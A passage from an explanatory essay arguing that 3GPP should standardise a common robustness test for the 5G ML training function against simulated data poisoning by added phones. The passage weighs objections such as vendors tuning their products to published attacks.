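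But 3GPP could standardise a test without standardising an algorithm. A laboratory could give every vendor's MTLF the same two months of simulated movements, once without the 400 added phones and once with them, and compare each MTLF's two forecasts for the business park. The test might require that the added phones raise the forecast by no more than 20%. A vendor could meet that limit by restricting each source's influence, by detecting the convoy or by some new method, and the laboratory wouldn't need to know which. Ericsson itself favours standardised security assurance for AI, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

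Vendors could object that simulated movements don't resemble every operator's network, and that the 20% limit may be too strict for a business park and too lax for a hospital. Both are good reasons for operators to repeat the test on their own data with their own limits. A more serious difficulty is that a vendor could tune its product to a published attack. The laboratory could keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, but this would make results from different years harder to compare. Testing would also cost more, because the MTLF has to train a new model for each version of the attack.

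Even so, the case for a common test is stronger than the case against it. In its studies of misbehaving network functions and cyberattacks, 3GPP criticised the proposed detection methods for lacking evidence of their accuracy or false alarm rates. Vendors can't produce comparable figures while each chooses its own data and attacks. A common test would provide that evidence and still let vendors choose their own algorithms.
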